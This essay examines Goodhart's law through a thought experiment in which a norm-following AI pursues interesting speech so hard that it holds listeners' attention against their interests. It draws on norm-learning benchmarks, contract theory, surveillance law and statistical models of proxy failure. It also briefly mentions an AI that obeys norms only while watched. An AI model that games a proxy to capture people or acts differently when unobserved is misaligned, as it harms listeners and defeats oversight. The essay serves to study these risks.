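# When an AI follows a human norm with superhuman skill: Goodhart's law and the maximally interesting speaker

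## The thought experiment of the maximally interesting speaker

Norms are a community's shared, mostly unwritten rules about what its members may, should or must not do. Some researchers in AI safety hope to build AI systems that infer these norms and obey them, which looks easier than giving a machine a full account of human values. But people developed their norms among other people, whose abilities have familiar limits, and a rule that works well among them can work badly for an agent that follows it with far more skill. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law says that a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once somebody selects hard for high scores on the measure.

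In a comment on "Following human norms", a January 2019 post by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, a reader asked what would happen if an AI followed norms with "dangerously superhuman skill". Suppose people had a very strong norm that anyone may say whatever they like, and that it is good to say things others will find interesting. This is harmless among humans, who can only push a little towards what the reader called "the not totally dull". An AI following the same norm would find a sequence of words that maximizes interest, in effect hacking the listener's brain.

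The reader's comment is a few sentences long and gives no evidence that any string of words can seize a listener's attention more or less completely. A weaker version of the worry, which needs less proof, is that a good enough speaker keeps people listening well past the point where listening does them any good. That doesn't require hacking anyone's brain, and someone in the same thread remarked that the media already amplify controversy instead of truth. The weaker version is enough to cause problems for an AI that follows norms.

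### What Shah proposed, and how he answered

Shah's post belongs to a series on value learning, the attempt to have an AI work out what people want from how they behave. An earlier post in the series, *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the most demanding version, in which the AI learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. A utility function is a numerical score for how good each outcome is. If it captured what humans care about, the AI could serve their interests better than they could themselves. But small errors in the function can lead to bad results, and one commenter on that post doubted that learning it from data would help. The commenter argued that somebody still has to specify how to interpret the data, will get that wrong, and will end up "Goodharted".

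In "Following human norms" Shah offered a more modest goal. He split the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He expected ordinary AI research to keep making progress on the first, and wanted work to focus on the second because catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know what not to do. Children learn not to litter, not to take other people's things, and what not to say in public. People don't tell a cleaner not to break the vases, but they still expect the cleaner not to break one on purpose. Contracts also rely on unwritten norms, because no contract spells everything out. An AI might infer such norms from the state of the world around it. For example, a clean carpet suggests that people here don't walk on it in muddy shoes.

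Shah was optimistic mainly because people learn the norms of their society fairly well, which shows that learning norms is a solvable problem, whereas nobody has a good definition of human values. In his view, a norm-following AI would be a powerful tool that avoids wrecking things while humans decide where the future goes, though it would not share human values. He thought it plausible that this would be enough to avoid catastrophe. He argued that the approach was easier than ambitious value learning, but left open whether it was easier than other approaches.

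Shah agreed that the reader's example of the interesting speaker was a potential problem. He connected it to a risk he had already listed, which was that powerful AI will probably bring rapidly evolving technologies, and these might require rapidly changing norms. Elsewhere in the thread, someone asked how worried he was that a goal-directed system would find the nearest unblocked strategy, the closest permitted substitute for whatever the norms forbid. He said it was too early to tell. He thought such workarounds were very likely if the norms are built into the machine in some fixed form, but that things might be fine if the norms keep evolving about as fast as the world does.

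That is a reasonable answer, but the interesting speaker doesn't quite fit the usual pattern for new technologies, in which people see the harm, complain, and change the rule. Part of the harm here is that people want to hear more, so they may complain late or not at all. The speaker could also join the discussion of what the rule should be. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects something similar in the legal system, where AI agents would help shape the law that applies to them.

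### The terms, applied to the one case

A definition of "norm" precise enough to compute with comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*. They define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that everyone can see. NormGym itself is a test for AI agents: a simulated community on a grid, laid out as a café or a clothing store, say, where a newcomer has errands to run and must work out a rule that nobody tells it. The newcomer's reward at each step is

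$$R = R_{task} - \lambda\omega$$

where $R_{task}$ is what it earns from its errand, $\omega$ is 1 if its move breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty.

Under the speech norm, everything one might say is permissible, so $\omega$ is always 0 and the penalty drops out of the formula, leaving only $R_{task}$. If the speaker's task is to interest people, it does best by being as interesting as possible, and the norm does not affect what it says. The formula shows that a permission does little to restrain an agent that has a goal, though Li and colleagues did not build NormGym to study this, and their norms all forbid or require something.

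The speech norm is a *permissive norm*, which means it allows a wide range of acts and encourages some of them without specifying how far to go. A speaker can always be more interesting, whereas a person can comply completely with a norm against stealing.

A community presumably encourages interesting talk because it tends to do listeners some good, by informing them or amusing them in a way they are glad of afterwards. We can call this benefit V. Speakers can't see V directly, so they judge interest, U, by whether people lean in, reply, or come back the next day. Interest is then a *proxy* for benefit, a measurable stand-in for what people want from a conversation.

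*Optimisation power* is how strongly an agent can select, from its possible actions, those that score highest on some measure. A crude way to gauge it is to count the options the agent compares. A dinner guest thinks of perhaps three remarks and makes the most promising one. If the three are random draws from the things people say at dinners, and the guest judges well, the chosen remark lands on average at the 75th percentile for interest, which is enough to make the guest pleasant company. A machine that compares a million such remarks lands on average at about the 99.9999th percentile. A machine that can also compose remarks no guest would think of could say something more interesting than anything people say at dinners.

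Goodhart's law concerns what happens to V as U increases. Between a dull remark and a decent one, U and V mostly rise together, so the norm is useful. At much higher levels of U, the top remarks may exploit responses that listeners have whether or not a remark is good for them. How soon V stops rising with U, and whether it then levels off or falls, depends on facts about speech and listeners that the thought experiment doesn't supply.

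### An AI that understands the norm and keeps it

The speaker in the example breaks no rule, whereas many worries about delegating work to AI agents involve broken rules. Kolt describes a start-up whose founder sets agents to scrape websites for market research, search patent databases and write forecasts for investors. The agents may have violated the websites' terms of service, infringed other inventors' rights or committed fraud with the glowing forecasts. But Kolt also argues that human law did not develop with superintelligent agents in mind, and that agents that comply dutifully may still cause harm. This is legal reasoning about agents more capable than today's, so it supports the thought experiment only as a parallel, without adding observations.

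The speaker also understands what the people around it expect, which current models often don't. Li and colleagues gave each newcomer model 200 steps to live in its community and watch who drew sanctions, then tested what it had learned in new situations. They made the norms arbitrary (leave by a particular door, queue in a zigzag) so that models couldn't rely on customs they already knew. The strongest model finished its task without violating a norm in 55.3% of test episodes. The models could sometimes learn from their own penalties but struggled to learn from what happened to others.

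So AI agents don't yet pick up unfamiliar norms reliably. The thought experiment assumes that they do. Yet an AI with a perfect score in NormGym could still turn out to be the maximally interesting speaker, because NormGym measures whether an agent can find a limit and stay within it, and the speech norm has no set limit.

People who tell others to say what they like probably don't mean to allow speech that takes over the listener, so the AI has probably misread the norm. But an AI that learns norms from what people do and what they punish would have trouble discovering this. In NormGym, at least one background agent breaks the rule in every learning episode, by design, so that the newcomer has something informative to see. No human has ever been able to break a rule against overwhelmingly interesting speech, so there is no record of punishment from which to infer one. The nearest evidence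 is how people treat con artists and demagogues, whom they mostly condemn for lying or for what they incite, and much less for being hard to stop listening to.

The AI would have to reason from the norm's purpose instead, as humans do. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) ran experiments with artificial agents that passively learn existing norms and then comply with them. They point out that people are far more flexible. Because people can reason about what a norm does, they can also decide when following it makes sense, and they adapt it to new circumstances. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise calls for agents that understand norms and can adapt to them. It warns that autonomous agents taking over human roles, from remote workers to moderators, may strain and ultimately break the norms that people maintain.

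An AI that reasoned about purposes would notice that being interesting is supposed to serve the listener, but noticing may not be enough. The AI would also have to let that purpose override the encouragement it has learned to act on, and an AI built only to comply has no reason to do so. The objection therefore mostly shifts the problem from understanding the norm to caring about its purpose, and a better understanding of the norm wouldn't give the AI a reason to care.

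The maximally interesting speaker aims to be interesting and could say so if anyone asked. It differs from an AI with a concealed aim, which might obey every norm while people were watching and stop later. A search for lies or secret plans in the speaker would find nothing, because the problem is how well it does something that everyone encouraged it to do.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

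1. The norm sets no upper limit. It permits any speech and encourages interesting speech, with no point at which a speaker has been interesting enough.
2. The norm had good results because speakers were weak. Human speakers could raise interest only a little, and over that range interest and benefit went together.
3. The AI is a strong speaker. It can find speech that holds attention far better than anything a human would say, including speech that does so without benefiting the listener.
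4. The AI uses its strength on interest.

It follows that the AI, while complying with the norm, will hold listeners' attention against their interests.

Premise 1 is true of the example by stipulation. "Limits on human ability that norms leave unstated" covers whether real norms have the same structure, and "Rewriting norms for actors more capable than humans" covers whether a community could make the premise false by writing a limit into the norm. Premise 2 is the causal claim that removing the speakers' weakness would also remove the good results. "What harder search does to a rule that used to work" tests this claim and covers what happens if the AI searches less hard.

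Premise 3 could fail in two ways. First, listeners might be hard to capture no matter how skilled the speaker is. "How well listeners resist speakers better than any human" examines this possibility. Second, the most interesting speech might be true, funny and useful, so listeners would have little to complain about. "How speech can hold attention without serving the listener" covers that case.

Shah's proposal most directly casts doubt on premise 4. Another commenter under his post observed that norms only constrain behaviour and don't single out one best policy, unlike a reward to maximise. An AI that knows only what to avoid has no reason to be as interesting as possible. It might talk about as entertainingly as people do and get on with its work. Premise 4 holds only if the AI treats the community's encouragement as a target, or if the job its makers gave it pushes it to maximise interest.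 Shah left it to ordinary AI research to teach an AI what to do, so whether premise 4 holds depends on what that research rewards. "What language models learn when trained on human reactions" covers the evidence.

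## Limits on human ability that norms leave unstated

The reader who invented the speech norm in the thought experiment didn't give it an upper limit. Real norms often lack one too, because people make rules against things that somebody might otherwise do. For example, towns have no bylaw against reading a neighbour's letters through the sealed envelope, because nobody is expected to do that.

The legal scholar Harry Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, built a theory on this observation. Law restrains people, but so do prices, social norms, and physical or technical obstacles. Some of those obstacles are deliberate, such as fences. Others result from the state of technology at the time, and Surden calls these latent structural constraints. For example, people expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private because nobody can see into it from a distance, so there is no need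 to forbid looking. Surden also discusses paper court files, which can contain Social Security numbers and financial details. A snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and search through thousands of pages. That effort prevented widespread snooping until searchable court records appeared on public websites.

Surden argues that policymakers pay little attention to such an obstacle while it works, because they see that the unwanted behaviour isn't happening and don't ask why. So when the law doesn't address something, we can't conclude that anybody decided to allow it. He suggests that policymakers ask early whether they would want a law if the obstacle disappeared, because a new technology can remove it abruptly.

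Surden wrote about privacy, and he treats which interests deserve protection as a matter of policy. But his reasoning also applies to speech. People have never needed a rule against overwhelmingly interesting speech, because several limits on human speakers have kept anyone from encountering it.

### What holds a human speaker back

Talking takes time and effort. Someone who wants to keep a friend on the phone until three in the morning has to stay up too, and can't do this with many friends in the same week. Print and broadcasting let one speaker reach many people at once, but only by sending everybody the same words. An AI system can hold a great many conversations at once, fit each one to its listener, and never get tired, so it has almost no such limit. Its makers could add one, such as a cap on conversation length or daily messages.

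Human speakers consider only a few things to say and can hardly test any of them. A best man can try his wedding toast on his wife, but he can't give it a thousand times to find the version the guests like best. An AI could estimate the reaction to each of thousands of drafts, drawing on records of more conversations than anyone has in a lifetime. Its makers could limit how many drafts it compares, but that wouldn't fully restore the human limit, because training is itself a search that repeatedly adjusts the system towards responses that score well. Even a single draft may therefore be the result of a great deal of selection.

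Competing motives also limit how interesting people are. Suppose a woman tells her colleagues at lunch about a friend's divorce. She leaves out the best detail because it would hurt the friend. She doesn't make up a better ending because that would be dishonest, and she stops after five minutes because she wants her colleagues to like her. Each choice makes the story less interesting. An AI has motives like hers only if its training produces them. Developers do train their models to be honest and avoid harm, so an AI could have this limit at least in part, but there are two difficulties.

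Kindness is harder to measure than interest. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on a finding from economics that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks pull effort away from the others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. They think designers of AI systems should likewise sometimes avoid rewarding something easily measured when they can't reward other things that matter. A developer who followed this advice would be wary of rewarding a system for holding attention, even if interesting conversation was one of their goals.

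The other difficulty is that competing motives strong enough for the temptations human speakers face could be too weak for a speaker with much better options. Suppose the woman at lunch gives equal weight to interest and kindness, and the detail about the divorce would add one point of interest but take away two points of kindness. She leaves it out. Now suppose an AI with the same weights finds a way of telling the story that adds ten points of interest and takes away the same two points of kindness. The AI tells the story that way.

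Finally, human speakers have to face their listeners again. If a man corners people at parties, they start avoiding him. This restrains him because people recognise him and he minds being avoided. An AI usually talks to its listener in private, where no one else can notice, and a listener's annoyance has no effect on it unless its makers arrange for that. The company behind it can lose annoyed customers, so there is still some penalty, but the company won't lose customers if the AI is so interesting that they can't stop listening.

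Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that external penalties, such as damages or exclusion from business, are hard to apply to AI. They are more hopeful about guilt and shame. Designers could build a system that assigns a loss to any act it predicts a human community would judge wrongful. This would give the AI something like a conscience, but only for acts whose judgement it can predict.

So an AI could have a substitute for each of the four limits, though some would work better than others. The important difference is that somebody has to decide to install a substitute and can later decide to remove it, whereas no human speaker can decide to stop needing sleep. Even so, a substitute can be strong while it is in place. Surden compares a legal speed limit, which a driver can break at the risk of a fine, with a computer in the car that prevents the offence by capping the speed at 100 miles per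 hour. A cap on an AI's conversations would work like the car's computer.

### The unwritten part of a contract

The idea that norms supply what people leave unsaid comes from the study of contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield brought it to AI. They compare an AI's reward function, the scoring rule that defines its task, to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people routinely can't write one. The parties don't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to renegotiate or have a court fill it when more information is available. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for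 $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Contracts work despite their missing terms because the community around them supplies those terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a woman whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. When a vase is in her way, she walks around it, though the contract doesn't mention vases. She expects that if she broke it, she would have to pay for it, lose the job, face criticism or feel guilty. A robot rewarded for each box but not penalized for breaking the vase will ignore the vase. Giving the robot a list of norms wouldn't solve this, in their view, because the right action varies so much with context. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, or the vase might be sacred. They want an AI that can predict, as the woman does, how the community would respond to an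 act in its context.

This explains how a limit can affect people's behaviour without appearing in any agreement. But the woman can work out the term about the vase only because people around her have often dealt with broken things. The norms that fill gaps in contracts also have gaps. For example, they state no limit on how interesting someone's speech can be, and there are no past responses from which to infer one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* doesn't discuss gaps of this kind.

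Suppose a library lets members borrow as many books as they can carry. The librarians who wrote the rule assumed that people would carry the books in their arms. For years nobody takes more than a dozen, so no dispute leads anyone to notice that the rule sets no number. Then a member arrives with a forklift. He has complied with the wording, and only now do the librarians realize that they had relied on how much a person can carry to limit borrowing.

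A conscientious member with a forklift would ask at the desk first. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point about the woman with the boxes, who can turn to lawyers and courts when she can't tell what the community would sanction. An AI could ask too, a remedy that takes little effort. But it would have to recognise that the question was open, which is difficult under a permissive norm because the permission seems to settle it.

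### How cost protected people from the police

American law on police surveillance is a well-documented case of a missing limit. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, but following somebody along a public road didn't count as a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers had used a beeper, a simple radio transmitter, to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that the driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads, where anyone could see the car. The defendant warned that this would allow surveillance of any citizen. The Court left that problem for later, replying that different principles could apply if technology reached that point.

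In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car for four weeks with a GPS device. The US Supreme Court ruled narrowly, on the ground that the police had physically trespassed on the vehicle. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but objected to the reasoning. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy had been practical, not constitutional or statutory. Long surveillance was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and watching one car constantly for four weeks would have required a large team of agents. Three other justices joined his opinion, and a fifth, Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that even short-term monitoring can reveal a great deal about a person's life.

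In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made Alito's remark about cost part of its reasoning. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records from a wireless carrier without a warrant. The majority held that this was a search, reasoning that people had expected the police not to catalogue their every movement and that for the most part the police could not have done so. With phone records, officers didn't need to choose in advance whom to follow, because they could reconstruct anyone's past movements at the click of a button.

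The latest step is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police learned little from witnesses and cameras except that he seemed to have been talking on a phone. They then obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone inside a given area at a given time. This one covered the area within 150 metres of the credit union for one hour. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed these to nine, asked for two hours of their movements, and then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

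The data came from a Google service called Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, and could show which floor of a building it was on. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining such data is a search, even when it covers only two hours. It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

According to the opinion, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Part of this growth presumably came from police forces hearing about a new technique, but it also suggests that the cost of watching people, rather than any reluctance to do it, had limited the police before. In *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, Jacobs quotes the computer scientist Jason Hong, who similarly said that when costs fall by orders of magnitude, the police may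 be more inclined to use a tool all the time.

The dispute over duration shows why a lost natural limit is hard to replace. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The Court answered, among other things, that judges would then have to decide whether a search began at two hours, six hours or a day, and how often the clock would restart. While cost limited surveillance, nobody had to set a time limit. The Court avoided setting one by treating any amount of this data as a search. A community that wanted to limit interesting speech would find it harder to avoid setting a limit this way, because people want a good deal of interesting speech and would object to a rule covering all of it.

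Judges can agree that the expense of surveillance used to protect people and still disagree about who should write the missing rule. Alito, who made the point about expense clearly in *Jones*, also suggested there that legislatures might be better placed than courts to respond to new technology. He dissented in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026) reports that he called the *Chatrie* decision an "irresponsible escapade". One of his complaints was that the ruling would not change the outcome for Chatrie. Elena Kagan, who had joined Alito's opinion in *Jones*, wrote the majority opinion in *Chatrie*.

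Since July 2025, Google has stored Location History on users' own devices, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. This engineering decision restored an obstacle almost a year before the Court ruled. In Surden's terms, the obstacle is an explicit structural constraint, like a fence.

The surveillance cases strongly support the claim that a rule can depend on a practical limit that nobody wrote down. They also show that fixing such a rule can take a long time even when judges foresee the problem, since 43 years passed between *Knotts* and *Chatrie*. They are a weaker guide to speech, because people generally don't want the police to follow them, and a defendant who learns that it happened has a strong reason to challenge it in court. Listeners choose to listen, and may have [defences of their own](#).

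### Free speech when speakers were scarce

The legal scholar Tim Wu made a related argument in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017). The First Amendment bars the US government from restricting freedom of speech. Wu argued that its modern meaning took shape in the early twentieth century, when reaching an audience was expensive and the main threat to political speech was a government that prosecuted dissidents. Judges took for granted that speech was scarce and that listeners had attention to spare.

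Since then, speaking has become easy and attention has become scarce. Someone who wants to silence a critic can drown out the critic's words with a flood of other material, or set a crowd of online abusers on the critic, without needing a censor. Because the flood and much of the abuse are also speech, a doctrine that protects speakers from the government does little about either.

Wu's main concern was that some speakers drown out others, whereas the interesting speaker harms the people who listen to it. The two harms overlap, since time spent listening to one speaker can't be spent listening to others. In both cases, a rule that protects speakers worked well partly because speaking to many people was hard. Wu's argument doesn't show that the old rule is useless. Governments still prosecute their critics, and a rule that depends on an unstated condition can still serve its original purpose.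 The First Amendment also doesn't govern how private people talk to one another, so Wu's history is evidence about how lawyers write rules but only an analogy for everyday norms.

### Limits that communities did write down

Communities sometimes write rules that cap skill or effort. It's bad manners to hog the conversation, for example, though people made that rule with bores in mind. Better examples are rules that people wrote after meeting someone unusually strong.

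Casinos invite customers to play blackjack as well as they can, which is safe because most customers play badly. In 1962 the mathematician Edward Thorp published *Beat the Dealer*, which taught readers to gain an edge by keeping track of the cards already dealt. Las Vegas casinos tightened the rules in 1964 but soon reversed the change because ordinary customers disliked it. The casinos found it easier to turn away skilled players individually. Later some players brought hidden computers, and in 1985 Nevada made it a crime to use a device to count cards, though counting in one's head stayed legal.

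Athletes had used stimulants for decades before the International Olympic Committee drew up a list of banned substances in 1967 and began testing the following year. The rules of a race encourage runners to go as fast as possible, and doping bans limit how they may become fast. Officials can partly enforce these bans because many of the substances leave traces in blood or urine.

For most of its history, the British House of Commons had no rule for ending a debate while members still wanted to speak. It hardly needed one, because members got tired and hungry. In 1881, Irish members who opposed a bill giving the government emergency powers in Ireland spoke in relays and kept the House sitting for 41 hours. The Speaker ended the debate on his own authority, and the House then wrote rules for closing debates. Each Irish member had ordinary stamina, but by taking turns they removed the limit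 on time and effort that the old practice had depended on.

These examples weaken any claim that norms must stay open-ended. If a community can recognise a strong actor, it can write a limit, and the same may be true of [new rules for AI](#). But all three communities had advantages that listeners may not have. The casinos were losing money, honest athletes were losing races, and the government couldn't pass its bill, so people with influence over the rules wanted to change them. The rule-makers also had something definite to prohibit or restrict: a device, a substance, or further hours of debate. Each rule was written only after a strong actor had appeared, and that delay is tolerable when the harm is small, such as a casino losing money for a year.

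The law of undue influence comes closest to a limit on persuasion. It lets courts undo agreements that one person obtained by overpowering another's judgement, even without lies or threats. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California appeals court considered the case of a teacher who resigned just after his arrest on criminal charges. By his account, he had gone about 40 hours without sleep when the superintendent and the principal came to his apartment and pressed him to resign immediately. The court held that he could try to have the resignation set aside. It listed the usual signs of excessive persuasion, including an unusual time or place, a demand to settle the matter at once, several persuaders against one person, and no chance to consult an adviser.

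So judges have been able to limit persuasion without setting a numerical limit. But the signs on the court's list mostly describe the circumstances in which people speak and have little to do with their skill. The maximally interesting speaker could show none of these signs if it talked to its listener alone, at a time the listener chose, without demanding anything. The teacher was also able to complain because the pressure stopped. His visitors went home, the charges against him were dropped, and some weeks later he asked for his job back. A listener whose speaker is available at every hour might not get a break to reconsider.

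## What harder search does to a rule that used to work

A much stronger speaker may provide no further benefit to listeners, or may start to harm them. Which happens depends on how interest relates to benefit, and a small statistical model helps show the difference.

### Interest as benefit plus error

Write the interest of an utterance as

$$U = V + D$$

where $V$ is the benefit to the listener and $D$ is the error, meaning whatever makes the utterance more or less interesting than its benefit warrants. A malicious rumour has a large positive $D$, and a clear explanation of a pension scheme probably has a negative one. Suppose that across the things people ordinarily say, $V$ and $D$ are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_D^2$. Zero stands for average talk here, which may still be worth hearing.

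How much benefit should we expect from an utterance whose interest is $u$? The covariance of $V$ and $U$ is $\sigma_V^2$, because $D$ is independent of $V$ and adds nothing to it. The variance of $U$ is $\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_D^2$. Now let $k = \sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_D^2)$. With this choice, $V - kU$ has no correlation with $U$. For jointly normal variables, no correlation means independence, so learning $U$ doesn't change the expected value of $V - kU$, which is zero. It follows that

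$$E[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_D^2}$$

If both variances are 1, half of an utterance's interest is benefit. A speaker who thinks of ten utterances and picks the most interesting gets an expected $U$ of about 2.2, and the listener gets a $V$ of about 1.1. A speaker who compares a million gets about 6.9, and the listener gets about 3.4.

This is somewhat disappointing, because the utterance is only half as good as it seems. A speaker who could see $V$ directly and chose the best of a million utterances would reach about 4.9. But the listener is still three times better off with the strong speaker than with the weak one. If speech were like this, the norm would work better as speakers improved, and nobody would need to worry about the maximally interesting speaker.

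### One utterance in 100,000

Now suppose that one utterance in 100,000 compels attention and harms the listener, with $U = 10$ and $V = -10$. An interest of 10 is about seven standard deviations above average, so ordinary utterances almost never beat it, and a speaker who finds a harmful utterance will pick it.

| Utterances compared | Expected $V$ if no harmful ones exist | Chance of picking a harmful one | Expected $V$ if they do exist |
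|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1 in 100 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 63% | −5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 99.995% | −10.0 |

The weak speaker comes across a harmful utterance about once in 10,000 tries. The strong speaker almost always picks one, since a million utterances contain ten of them on average. The listener's expected benefit peaks when the speaker compares around 1,500 utterances, and falls below the level of average talk when the speaker compares around 25,000.

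Studying how people talk would give almost no warning of this, because including the harmful utterances lowers the correlation between interest and benefit only from 0.707 to 0.706.

The norm always permitted the harmful utterances. It was safe because of the *base distribution* (which utterances people produce, and how often) and because each speaker compared only a few utterances. So we can't conclude from its good record that everything it permits is safe.

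I chose one in 100,000 because it makes the arithmetic easy, and the result depends heavily on it. If harmful utterances were one in a billion, the speaker who compares a million would pick one only about once in 1,000 tries. So the model doesn't show that any real speaker would reach the harmful region, or that the region exists. But a machine that composes its own remarks could produce harmful ones more often than people do.

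### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The two versions of the model show different kinds of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the disappointment in the all-normal model. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so the winner is usually less good than it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this form is the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. In the speech model, that means halving the apparent interest of every utterance. This corrects the listener's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the speaker still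 picks the same utterance.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk, which a coach extrapolating from ordinary players would not have predicted. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, people fit a simple rule to a limited range, and the terms they left out matter outside it. In the second, which they call a change in regime, the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Their example is an instrument that underestimates wind speeds above the level it was designed for. The harmful utterance fits the second version, because $V$ is about half of $U$ in ordinary talk but is $-10$ at $U = 10$.

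In *causal* Goodhart, somebody changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A teacher can raise pupils' marks by altering them, without teaching anything. If a community judges how interesting a speaker is by how long people stay, the speaker can score higher by blocking the door.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the reward, though they treat it as doubtful history. The maximally interesting speaker is somewhat like the cobra breeders if the community's encouragement has become its goal. Its behavior would then be what Manheim and Garrabrant call a "non-causal cobra effect", in which an incentive leads an agent to search and the search produces an extremal failure. This can happen even if the speaker has no wish to harm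 the listener.

The extremal mechanism matters most for the speech norm. *Embedded Agency* calls it harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful. Typical outputs avoid the problem, but a system that optimises too hard produces outputs outside the typical range.

### How large the rare errors are

The harmful utterance was added to the model by hand. A few researchers have asked when something like it would arise from the statistics alone, and the answer depends largely on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. With a normal distribution, which has a light tail, an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. Under a power law, which has a heavy tail, doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by some fixed factor, perhaps six.

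El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same equation, in which a measure equals a goal plus an independent error. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, harder selection keeps improving the goal, although the correlation between measure and goal among the top options falls extremely slowly towards zero. They then cap the goal at 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal reaches a plateau and further selection neither helps nor harms, which they call weak Goodhart. If the error follows a power law, the goal improves for a while and then drops sharply, and among the top options a higher measure goes with a lower goal. They call this strong Goodhart.

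The drop occurs because benefit is capped, so an enormous score must come almost entirely from an enormous error. Since the error is independent of the benefit, it is as likely to accompany a bad option as a good one. Extreme selection therefore becomes random with respect to the goal, and the expected benefit returns to what it was without selection.

For speech, this result is milder than "strong Goodhart" suggests, because the listener loses only the gains from selection and ends up with average talk. The outcome can be much worse than average only if the error depends on the benefit, so that the most overrated utterances are also bad ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected goal can then fall without limit as selection increases. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. The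 harmful utterance in the speech model also relies on dependence, because the error of 20 occurs exactly where the benefit is $-10$.

So the important question about speech is whether what makes it more compelling than it deserves also tends to make it bad for the listener. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give one reason to expect this, which they present as speculative. If a measure can't go very high, a huge error can only come from a terrible outcome. Interest is probably such a measure, because a listener has only 24 hours a day to give. But this establishes only what a huge error would require, not that any speech has one.

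El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a user whose tastes shift towards whatever an algorithm recommends, more strongly than the algorithm's designers assume. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and scored each one on the designers' mistaken measure and on the true goal. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, and a model in which content is a single number shouldn't persuade anyone by itself. But it does show that a mistake about one fact, in this case how easily the user forms habits, can cause the damage.

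Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. For normal variables with covariance $c$ between benefit and error, and with benefit varying more than error, they find that under hard selection

$$E[V \mid U > m] \approx \frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_D^2 + 2c}\,m$$

When $c = 0$, this is the ratio derived above. They call this result benign Goodhart because the measure becomes less informative among the top options, but the goal still increases without limit. So dependence alone does no great harm when the tails are light.

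Their other case combines dependence with a heavy-tailed error, arranged so that large errors go with small benefits. The expected benefit falls to its minimum as selection increases and, surprisingly, falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. A heavy tail is therefore a warning sign, but once benefit and error are linked, the tail's thickness is a poor guide to how fast the benefit will fall.

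### Where the turning point lies

The safe amount of selection varies enormously with the shapes of the distributions of the goal and the error, which nobody has measured for speech. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In another of their examples, where the goal also has a fairly heavy tail, strong Goodhart sets in only when selection reaches about one option in four million.

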